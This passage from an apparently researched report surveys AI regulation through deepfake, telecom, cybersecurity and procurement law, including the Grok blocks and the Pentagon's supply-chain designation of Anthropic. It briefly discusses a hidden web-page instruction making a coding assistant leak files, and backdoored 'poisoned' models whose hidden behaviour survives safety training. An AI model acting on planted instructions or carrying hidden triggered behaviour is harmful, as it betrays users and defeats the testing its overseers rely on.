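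The duty covers services that mainly provide a forum for user content, as well as those that regularly publish nonconsensual intimate images. X is plainly such a forum, but a private image generator probably is not, so the act would have applied more easily to Grok's public replies than to pictures in its app. The act applies only once an image is published, so someone who makes a fake and keeps it has not broken this law. It also does not require any company to change its model.

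In Europe, neither the DSA nor the GDPR sets an equivalent deadline for removing these images, as *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) points out. The researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, 46 of them women. That wording is broad, since they found manipulated images actively hosted for only eight. But the paper is right that most of the harm is on small and often offshore sites, while the DSA's strongest duties apply to the largest platforms. A 48-hour rule would help a victim who finds her picture on X, but an anonymous site abroad can ignore it.

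### Model design and free speech

A host can comply with a takedown deadline by deleting a file, without any change to the model. Developers can meet many duties to prevent certain outputs by filtering prompts and answers, but Australia's standard requires testing and may require changes to the model itself. If a developer publishes its model's weights, users can remove an external filter, so the developer has more reason to keep abusive material out of the training data.

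The EU has now put such a duty into its AI statute. Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without consent, with fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The version lawmakers agreed in May also covered systems sold "without reasonable safety measures" against such use, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), which would include a general image generator whose maker never intended it for abuse. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed the ban when it had not enforced the DSA. Her objection is fair for images on X, but the ban fills a gap for standalone apps that aren't designated platforms.

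Free-speech objections are strongest against rapid-removal requirements. The Take It Down Act has no procedure for the person who posted an image to contest a removal request, and it protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith. Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation warn that people will use false complaints to suppress satire, journalism and legal pornography. Congress could reduce that risk by adding a right of reply and penalties for knowingly false requests, without leaving victims' images online during a dispute.

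American courts give political deepfakes more protection. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on deceptive AI election content, one because it conflicted with Section 230 and the other because it violated the First Amendment. Sexual images of real children are easier to restrict, but in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) the Supreme Court struck down a ban on sexual images that only appeared to show minors, partly because making them harmed no child. Lawmakers drafting a broad American ban on models that can produce such images would have to account for that precedent.

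American courts have not resolved whether chatbot text is speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's suicide proceed, saying she was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed the ruling. If other judges also decline to treat chatbot output as speech, regulators will have more freedom to treat a harmful answer as a defective product and demand changes to its design. If judges do treat it as speech, a rule aimed at particular ideas or subjects will usually face strict scrutiny, even when the company can comply by adjusting a filter.

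## Telecom law applied to AI services

Telecom law applies to the network between an AI company and its users, while content laws put duties on the company that runs a chatbot or the platform that shows its output. Phone companies and internet providers are local businesses that have to obey the regulator, so a government can act through them even when an AI developer has no office in the country and ignores the regulator.

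### AI voices on the phone

The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 requires callers to get "prior express consent" before calling a home line or a cellphone with "an artificial or prerecorded voice". Congress wanted to stop nuisance automated calls. It did not define "artificial" or "prerecorded voice".

In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcast networks, ruled that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act's restrictions on calls using an "artificial or prerecorded voice" cover AI-generated voices. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) classifies AI voice messages as artificial "because a person is not speaking them". A federal appeals court had described an artificial voice in similar terms a year earlier, and nobody who commented on the question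 opposed the FCC's reading.

The FCC also allowed no exception for AI that can hold a conversation. This closed a likely loophole, since a company might otherwise argue that its AI is equivalent to a live agent, whose calls do not need this consent. The FCC had already ruled in 2020 that a call uses a prerecorded voice even when a human operator chooses which clips to play.

A roofing company that wants to use an AI voice to call homeowners with an offer needs their written consent, because the call is advertising. The call must identify the company at the start and offer a way to opt out of further calls. A message that isn't advertising also needs consent, but not in writing. *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that AI robocalls are legal if the caller follows the rules, contrary to some headlines that said the FCC had made them illegal.

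The ruling covers only outgoing calls, so a bank can let an AI answer its phones. It imposes no duty on companies that sell voice-cloning software. People who receive unlawful calls can sue the caller for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was willful.

### The New Hampshire calls

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters got a call in which a voice that sounded like President Biden's told them to save their vote for November. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script and had an acquaintance, a street magician, produce the audio with ElevenLabs software for $150. A calling firm then placed 9,581 calls, which displayed the phone number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party who knew nothing about them.

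The FCC fined Kramer $6 million, or about $626 a call. It also proposed a $2 million fine for Lingo Telecom, the carrier that put many of the calls onto the network. According to the FCC, Lingo had given them the highest level of caller ID attestation, which made other carriers less likely to spot the false number. RCR Wireless' *FCC settles with voice provider over political deepfake robocalls* reports that Lingo settled for $1 million and agreed to a compliance plan.

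The FCC based neither penalty on its AI ruling, which it issued 18 days after the calls. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024) notes that the FCC accused neither Kramer nor Lingo of breaking the 1991 act. Kramer's fine rested on the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which bans sending false caller ID with intent to defraud or cause harm. He could have drawn the same fine if a human impressionist had made the calls from the same spoofed number. Kramer, who said he wanted to provoke stricter AI rules, also faced state criminal charges, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him in June 2025.

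### What has happened to the ruling

In August 2024 the FCC proposed further rules that would define AI-generated calls and require callers to disclose their use. It does not appear to have adopted a final rule. A federal appeals court made adopting one harder in January 2025, when it struck down a separate FCC rule on telemarketing consent for requiring more than the ordinary meaning of "prior express consent".

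The Supreme Court then weakened the FCC's 2024 ruling. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (June 2025), it held that district courts hearing private lawsuits do not have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the 1991 act. Judges in these cases can decide for themselves whether a cloned voice is "artificial". Most would probably agree with the FCC, since its reading is close to the word's plain meaning, but callers can now argue otherwise.

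Bode (2026) reports that the Supreme Court voted 8–1 in June to uphold the FCC's fines on AT&T and Verizon, which had sold access to customers' location data. The ruling strengthened the agency's power to issue fines.

A petition threatens the ruling more directly. On August 31, 2026, Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the FCC to let any political caller ring cellphones with prerecorded or AI voices without consent. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) lists the conditions the group offered, which already apply to noncommercial calls to home landlines: no more than three calls to a number in 30 days, an automated opt-out and a do-not-call list. The FCC took comments until October 19, and the request was still pending the next day, two weeks before the midterm elections.

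The group's president, David McIntosh, told the Associated Press that calls to voters deserve at least as much constitutional protection as delivery updates, which callers can already send without consent. Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democrat, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation", according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026).

McIntosh's comparison is weak, because people who get a delivery update have usually ordered something. His request might also create a constitutional problem, because an exemption for political calls would favor one subject of speech over others. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down the same act's exemption for calls collecting government debt for that reason, and left the general ban in place.

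A less disputed change would affect people who have already consented to calls. The FCC's draft order *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), scheduled for a vote on September 30, would let callers apply a stop request to only one category of informational call and choose the one method people must use to make the request. The draft records support from both banks and consumer groups, since a customer who stops payment reminders may still want fraud alerts.

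### How a regulator blocks a service

A regulator usually blocks a chatbot by sending internet providers a list of domain names and telling them to stop connecting customers to those sites. Providers can do this in three main ways.

The cheapest blocking method uses the domain name system (DNS), the directory that turns a name such as grok.com into the numeric address of a server. The internet provider changes its own copy of the directory so that the name leads nowhere or to a warning page. A customer can get around this in a minute by switching to another directory, such as Google's free one. In September 2024 Malaysia's regulator told providers to redirect requests meant for outside directories back to their own, but dropped the plan within days after a public outcry.

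A provider can also discard all traffic to the server's numeric address. But many websites share addresses through large hosting companies, so this can block unrelated sites. The third method is to inspect traffic for the site's name, which is usually unencrypted when a browser opens a secure connection. This requires expensive equipment, and newer forms of encryption hide the name. A virtual private network (VPN), which sends traffic through a server in another country, gets around all three methods unless the state also blocks VPNs.

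Chatbots are also hard to block because the same model is often available in several places. If an internet provider blocks Grok's website, people can still use the Grok account on X, and the provider can't easily block that account without blocking all of X.

### The Grok blocks

On January 10, 2026, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, during the scandal over the chatbot's sexualized images of real people. Malaysia followed a day later and the Philippines within the week. Turkey had acted against Grok in July 2025 over its insults to President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan.

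| Country | Law cited | Duration | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 2020 ministerial rules for private online services | January 10 to February 1, 2026 | X promised safeguards in writing, and the ministry kept the right to block again |
| Malaysia | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | January 11 to 23, 2026 | The regulator accepted that X had added safeguards |
| Philippines | Laws on cybercrime and child sexual abuse material | Mid-January to January 21, 2026 | xAI promised to remove the image-altering function |
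| Turkey | Internet Law No. 5651 and the crime of insulting the president | From July 9, 2025, for particular posts | No end date announced |

Indonesia has no AI statute. Gunadi's *Building trust in the algorithm* explains that the country's general rules on electronic systems apply instead, and that an AI can count as an "electronic agent", a device operated by a person that acts automatically on information. The 2020 rules require online services to keep prohibited material off their systems, and they let the ministry block services that don't. The ministry used these rules in 2022 to block PayPal and the games store Steam for failing to register, so it already had a working procedure before people began using Grok to generate images.

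Malaysia's regulator first sent notices to X and xAI, on January 3 and 8, and concluded from the replies that the companies were relying mainly on users to report bad images. The legal basis for the Philippine block was less certain. In 2014 the country's Supreme Court struck down a section of the cybercrime law that let the Justice Department block material without a court order, although a later law requires internet providers to block child sexual abuse material.

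Turkey's measure against Grok was much narrower than early headlines suggested. An Ankara court approved it at prosecutors' request, and the telecom regulator carried it out. Yaman Akdeniz, a Turkish expert on internet law, said the order covered about 50 of Grok's posts, and the transport minister said there was no general ban. Such orders can remove answers people have already seen, but they don't stop the model from producing similar ones.

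The blocks were easy to evade. The Guardian reported within days that people in Indonesia and Malaysia could still use Grok, and the chatbot's own account on X called the Malaysian block "pretty lightweight". Nobody appears to have measured how many people got around the blocks. Even a block that is easy to evade keeps out casual users, who probably made many of the images, but it would do little to stop someone determined to misuse a model.

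The effect of the blocks is also hard to measure, because X was under pressure from Britain, India and the EU as well when it restricted Grok on January 14. All three Southeast Asian governments restored access after that date, partly because of promises, though Grok's website still hosted sexual deepfakes in June. The blocks did give these governments bargaining power, far sooner than British and European investigators reached a decision.

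### Executive Order 14365 and state AI laws

In the United States, the federal government has tried to use telecom law to stop states from regulating AI. President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on December 11, 2025. Section 6 directs the FCC's chair to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that preempts, or overrides, conflicting state laws. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are obvious targets because they work largely through disclosure.

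The order also directs the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", for part of a federal program that pays for broadband connections.

Brendan Carr, the FCC's chair, had been looking for a way to override state AI laws since the summer of 2025, when the administration's AI Action Plan told the agency to review them. In September he cited the Communications Act as a possible basis, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Plan Spurs FCC Review of State Regulations* (2025). The most relevant part, Section 253, lets the FCC override state requirements that prohibit a company from providing a "telecommunications service" or have that effect. The FCC then asked about AI laws in an inquiry into obstacles to building wired networks. The theory is that a state law that makes AI harder to use also hinders the networks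 that depend on AI.

AI models don't fit the statute's definition of telecommunications, which is sending information of the user's choosing "without change in the form or content". Unlike a phone company, which delivers the caller's words, a chatbot responds to a question with something new. Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns on communications policy, argues in *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* that nothing in the act appears relevant to AI and that the FCC has never claimed authority over it.

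The attorneys general of 23 jurisdictions made a similar objection in the network inquiry. Their state laws cover matters such as rent-setting software and consumer scams. Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption* quotes their view that none of these laws is "remotely related" to limiting telecommunications networks. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, and two allies told the FCC that Congress had given the agency no such jurisdiction.

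Court rulings on broadband further weaken Carr's position. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that the FCC could not issue a blanket ban on state net neutrality laws after giving up its own authority to regulate broadband in that way. In January 2025 another appeals court ruled that broadband is not a telecommunications service. If the FCC lacks that power over broadband, it will struggle to claim it over a chatbot that people reach through broadband. Carr's theory could work for a narrow class of laws that does not include SB 53, such as a state ban on the AI that phone companies use to route calls.

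The FCC has done little since the order. Its 90-day deadline starts only when the Commerce Department publishes a list of onerous state laws, which was due by March 11, 2026. FedScoop reports that Carr, when asked about preemption, said the agency would start a proceeding and was "open-minded on where that goes". The FCC does not appear to have opened one by early December.

The FTC has moved faster on a parallel instruction. In a proposed policy statement, open for comment until July 31, the FTC (2026) argued that federal law overrides Colorado's AI act where the two conflict. The FTC at least has clear authority over AI companies, since it polices deception in almost any business. Neither agency has ended the debate over federal preemption. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a December 2 panel where a Utah legislator, an industry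 representative and a privacy advocate were still debating it.

### Ten countries compared

*AI Regulation in Telecommunications* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Nene, 2025) provides the best comparative evidence on telecom law and AI. It reviews the telecom, cybersecurity, data protection and AI laws or policies of Australia, Brazil, China, Germany, India, Indonesia, Japan, Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. It checks each text for explicit or implicit provisions on AI failures, transparency, automated decisions and incident reporting.

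Researchers found that the four kinds of law operate separately, with little coordination. Most mainly cover older risks such as data breaches and unauthorized access, and do little to address models that grow less accurate over time, treat groups of people unfairly or make decisions nobody can explain. Telecom law addressed AI the least. In China, for example, companies must report a major data security incident within two hours, but no telecom rule provides a way to report an AI failure in the network.

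The study is mainly about AI inside telecom networks, such as software that manages traffic, so its findings apply only partly to chatbots that people reach over those networks. The researchers chose countries for their size and variety, and used their judgment to decide what a law implicitly covers. One of them works for India's telecom department, so he has practical knowledge of the subject and perhaps an interest in a larger role for such agencies.

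Comparing legal texts also doesn't show how officials use them. Indonesia's rules on electronic systems would score badly for their coverage of model drift or explainability, but its ministry used them to block a leading chatbot for three weeks.

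## Cybersecurity and supply-chain security law

Cybersecurity law can apply while a developer is still renting computers to train a model, whereas a telecom regulator can cut users off from a chatbot only after it launches. Supply-chain law lets a government keep a vendor's models out of its own systems and out of the work its contractors do for it.

### Reports on large training runs

In January 2024 the U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security proposed making American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report some of those customers' AI training. The proposal relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. In 2015 President Obama had declared an emergency over cyberattacks. President Trump ordered the identity checks in January 2021, and President Biden added the reporting requirement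 in October 2023.

Under the proposal, a cloud company would verify each foreign customer's identity and collect their name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and IP addresses. It would have to tell BIS within 15 days of learning that a deal with a foreign customer could lead to the training of a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks, such as finding software flaws. Biden's order set the threshold for a large model at 10^26 training operations until officials wrote a more detailed test. The report would name the customer and give the training run's estimated number of operations, its start and end dates, the type of chip used, and the customer's measures for protecting the model weights.

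Filing a report would not have stopped the training. A separate clause would have let the Commerce Department bar or restrict cloud accounts for individual foreigners or whole countries that it linked to cyberattacks.

BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, which removed the instruction to require training reports, but his own 2021 order still calls for identity checks. BIS's November 2026 rule on rented chips restricts rentals only for companies from China and other embargoed countries. It would not require a cloud company to tell the government if a Swiss company trained a frontier model on American servers.

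Even if the 2024 rule had been finalized, it would have missed some AI training, because providers often can't see what a customer is computing and a customer can divide its work among several providers. The limit on rentals is hard to enforce for the same reasons.

### Europe's rules for products and data centers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, whether or not they use AI. It covers a coding assistant installed on a laptop, along with any remote service from the same maker that the assistant needs to work. A chatbot used only through a website generally falls outside the act because it is a service rather than a product.

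Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any actively exploited flaw in their products since September 11, 2026. They have 24 hours to send a first warning and 72 hours for a fuller notice. The main duties start on December 11, 2027. Manufacturers must then sell products without known exploitable flaws, keep a list of the software components inside them, and in most cases provide security updates for at least five years. The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

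It isn't obvious what counts as a flaw in a language model. A coding assistant has an ordinary security flaw if a hidden instruction on a web page can make it leak its user's files. But the act probably does not apply when a user gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, because the product itself is still secure. The law therefore does much more to protect AI products from attackers than to prevent the products from being used to harm other people.

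The EU's NIS2 directive covers medium and large companies that provide cloud or data-center services. EU countries had to apply it from October 18, 2024, though many passed their national laws late. Companies must manage security risks, including those from their suppliers, and their boards must approve the measures. They must warn the authorities within 24 hours of a significant incident, send a fuller notice within 72 hours and normally file a final report within a month. The maximum fine for the most important operators must be at least 10 million euros or 2 percent of turnover.

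According to its introduction, NIS2's data-center category excludes facilities that a company owns and runs for its own purposes. A frontier developer could therefore keep its most valuable model weights in a data center outside this category, while a company that rents out servers to online shops has to comply. The AI Act's security duties for systemic-risk models fill part of this gap. China's Cybersecurity Law is broader than NIS2 because it covers anyone who runs a network.

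### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put the phrase "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its limits but kept those two bans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers had not foreseen what AI would do for surveillance when they wrote existing law.

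According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to make it supply Claude without limits. The two threats treated the company as both essential and a danger to national security.

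Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Formal letters arrived on March 4. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) identifies the two legal authorities as 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713, the relevant section of a 2018 procurement security act. According to Quartz (2026), the government had never before used the supply-chain-risk label against an American company.

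The Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks, and told them to write the ban into current and future contracts. The Pentagon also canceled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

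Contractors were unsure how far the ban went. Trade associations told the California court that their members had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Claude. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to weapons. Anthropic said the full restrictions could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

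### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts on March 9. The statutes are similar but differ on whose conduct can create a risk.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What it covers | Sensitive national security systems | A wider range of information technology that agencies buy |
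| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Latest ruling | Struck down, August 27, 2026 | Upheld 2–1, September 25, 2026 |
| Present state | The government may not enforce it | In force, with a request for rehearing |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the first designation and the two public directives in March, then ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims in August. The Pentagon's reasons came from a four-page memo in which Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic had become a greater risk by insisting on its terms and behaving in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public statements, and had wrongly given it no chance to respond beforehand.

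She also held that Section 3252 concerns covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. The section requires the defense secretary to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available and to explain this to Congress, but Hegseth discussed no alternatives in his letters to the congressional committees. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with the company.

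The government changed its account of the danger during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off mid-operation. Anthropic provided unrebutted evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government then argued that the company might "poison" a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it. She also noted that Michael had emailed Anthropic the day after the designation that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

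The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, declined on April 8 to suspend the designation under Section 4713 while it heard the case. Contractors therefore still had duties under that section after Lin's first order, as A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains. The Pentagon reaffirmed its decision on June 3, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*. In September, two of the three judges held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude posed a risk the statute covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

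At the hearing in May, the same two judges had stressed that AI models are unpredictable. One of them, Neomi Rao, called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models. If unpredictability alone justified excluding Anthropic, it would justify excluding every frontier developer, so the case depends on whether the Pentagon had good reason to distrust Anthropic in particular.

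The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them, but it cannot enforce Hegseth's wider boycott. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that favored the executive. The court does not appear to have decided by early December.

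### Can the Pentagon exclude a vendor it distrusts?

The security argument for the designation deserves more weight than Hegseth's public insults suggest. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, complains that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology" (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits, an arrangement no commander would want to depend on.

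A poisoned model is also technically plausible. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that hidden behavior deliberately trained into a model could survive standard safety training. The Pentagon's tests might miss such behavior if it appeared only under rare conditions. However, the same is true of any supplier's model, and the government produced no evidence that Anthropic had tampered with a model.

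The Pentagon could also have ended the relationship by switching to another supplier, which Lin said it was free to do. Anthropic had offered to help with the transition. The designation gave the Pentagon more control over subcontractors, which could otherwise have built Claude into military systems. The government raised that concern in court, but Michael's memo had not mentioned it, and Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could deal with it.

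The designation also had little to do with how safe Claude was. Neither statute sets a test for an AI model's reliability or dangerous abilities. Anthropic lost military business for refusing a use it considered unsafe, while a competitor with a less reliable model could have kept its contracts by accepting "any lawful use". *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry group CCIA, warns that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what can make them a supply-chain risk. The group's members sell to the government, but their concern is reasonable. Other developers now have a financial reason to keep quiet about their models' limits.

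Congress could keep most of the law's protection while making it much harder to use the law to punish companies. It could require the Pentagon to support any designation of an American AI company with a technical finding about the model or the company's access to it and, except in an emergency, to let the company respond first. The Pentagon would still be free not to buy the model.

### Government bans on Chinese AI apps

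Governments have excluded Chinese AI from their systems with far less litigation. In February 2025 Australia ordered federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's apps and web services from government devices. Taiwan restricted DeepSeek in government agencies, and Texas, New York and Virginia restricted it on state devices. In December 2025 Congress told the Pentagon to remove AI made by DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer. The Department of Homeland Security's October 2026 order covers civilian agencies.

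Such bans usually leave the public free to use the apps. Like the Anthropic designation, they are based on distrust of the supplier rather than a test of the model, but the reasons for distrust are more concrete than in Anthropic's case. DeepSeek stores users' data in China, where a 2017 law requires companies to assist state intelligence work. Foreign companies also have weaker constitutional rights in American courts, especially if they have no presence in the country.

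The argument about data doesn't apply when an agency runs DeepSeek's weights on its own computers, so a ban on the weights needs evidence about the model itself. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious flaws 19 percent of the time in ordinary tests, and 27 percent when the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was probably an accidental effect of training. Even so, an agency can use such a test to compare a suspect model with its competitors. The Pentagon made no such comparison in its published case against Anthropic.

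### What Executive Order 14409 requires

Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, mostly gives instructions to federal agencies. Within 30 days, the Pentagon and other departments had to prioritize defending their networks, and the Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators could voluntarily coordinate the search for software flaws and the release of fixes. The Department of Homeland Security had to issue binding directives to civilian agencies and help hospitals, banks and utilities get AI tools for defense.

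Officials had 60 days to carry out the part about frontier developers, which required them to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the US National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether their model qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They can also work with officials to choose those partners.

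None of this binds developers. Section 3(c) bars reading that section as authority for mandatory licensing or approval of new models, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* repeats the point. But the disclaimer applies only to Section 3, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department's export letter to Anthropic ten days later therefore didn't contradict the text of the order, although it had much the same effect as the licensing the White House had disclaimed.

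The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers or commit related crimes. The laws against these crimes bind everyone, including developers, but they predate the order.

### The NSA's request

The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research, according to Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. The agency reportedly wanted them to leave any further research to a small team that coordinated closely with it. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reports a request to pause, but says it is unclear whether all the laboratories complied. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the research. The NSA has since disputed the reports, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA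 says it isn't slowing AI*.

OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed the discoveries in a joint statement on December 5. Their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, which they said posed no immediate threat. The companies announced limits on access to the findings and new safeguards on their models, but they did not announce a pause.

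A legal order would have to rest on a law that lets officials impose the duty, and the company could normally challenge it in court. In his June letter, Lutnick named the provisions he relied on and threatened penalties. None of the published accounts describes anything similar from the NSA, so a company that continued its research would apparently have broken no law. The agency has no general power over private mathematical research. The government can impose secrecy on inventions in patent applications, and the Commerce Department might use an export letter to keep unpublished results from foreign employees, but neither would stop American researchers from working on the problem.

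In practice, refusing would still have been risky. Anthropic had received a supply-chain designation and an export order within four months, and both companies want government contracts. The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech, but a company relying on that ruling would have to show that the request carried a threat. It would also have to make the request public, which might reveal the weakness the NSA wanted to protect.

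VandeHei adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and he compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". He doesn't name the models or the legal authority, so outsiders cannot check the claim. If he is right, officials have used informal pressure to do what Executive Order 14409 did not authorize.

Secrecy was easier to justify before December. A public order to stop studying encryption would have revealed to foreign intelligence services where to look before anyone had replaced the vulnerable systems. Once the NSA issued its own public warning and the companies confirmed the discoveries, the government could have published what it had asked the companies to do, and under what authority, without disclosing any of the mathematics.

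## How AI law trackers decide what to include

Lawyers, officials and researchers often use trackers (public databases, maps or counts of AI laws and policies) to find out which rules apply to AI. Legislators look in them for precedents, and academics use them to judge which risks the law doesn't adequately address. An AI statute such as California's SB 53 is easy for a tracker to cover, but a chip export rule, a privacy order against a chatbot or a confidential letter to a developer is harder.

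### How a rule becomes an entry

The people who compile trackers follow roughly the same six steps, and information can drop out at each one.

| Step | What can go missing |
|---|---|
| Choose sources | Guidance and orders on an agency's own website, if staff check only legislatures and official journals |
| Search by keyword | Rules that use other words, such as "advanced computing items" |
| Apply the inclusion rule | Laws that bind AI developers but were written about something else |
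| Pick a unit | Differences in size, if a one-clause amendment and the EU AI Act each count once |
| Code the entry | Differences between documents that get the same label |
| Display it | Binding rules that appear among background notes |

A tracker's count can depend heavily on what it treats as a single entry. AGORA, an archive of AI rules run by Georgetown and Purdue universities, creates separate entries for the AI provisions scattered through the annual US defense authorization act, so that one act can add more entries than several stand-alone AI laws.

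Trackers can also give the same labels to orders on different subjects. Digital Policy Alert applies "design and testing standards" and "Artificial Intelligence authority governance" to President Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models and security, in its entry *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Executive Order*. It applies the same two labels to a 2025 order on using AI to find cures for childhood cancer, in *President signed Executive Order on Harnessing American AI Innovation*. Anyone who filters by those labels gets both orders and has to read them to see which one concerns frontier developers.

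Where a tracker places a measure matters because many people read only the main column. The *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker* from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) lists Australia's ban on DeepSeek on federal devices under "Wider AI context", along with ethics statements and a corporate plan. The country's voluntary AI safety standard appears in the column for AI-specific law and policy.

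### AGORA's written rule

In *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, Arnold, Schiff and colleagues complain that other trackers tend not to publish their criteria, and set out their own in detail. AGORA includes laws, regulations, standards and similar documents that "directly and substantively address the development ..." of AI.

The word "directly" generally excludes laws older than modern machine learning, even those broad enough to affect AI. "Substantively" excludes documents that mention AI only in passing. A document doesn't have to use the phrase "artificial intelligence", so a rule on self-driving cars or algorithmic decisions can qualify.

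Under this test, AI statutes qualify, and so do AI-specific rules made under older laws. Arnold and colleagues give the example of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which AGORA excludes, though it would include a regulation applying the act to discriminatory AI. By the same logic, the European privacy regulators' 2024 opinion on AI models would qualify, but the GDPR would not. A reader could therefore find those regulators' views on AI training but not the law that lets them ban a chatbot.

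Screeners must disregard mentions of AI in the explanatory text that accompanies a new regulation in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. This makes export controls difficult to classify, because an agency can explain there that it wants to limit AI training abroad, then write the binding part of the rule in terms of chip performance. A strict screener would leave that rule out, while a more flexible one could argue for including it because limiting the chips directly affects AI development.

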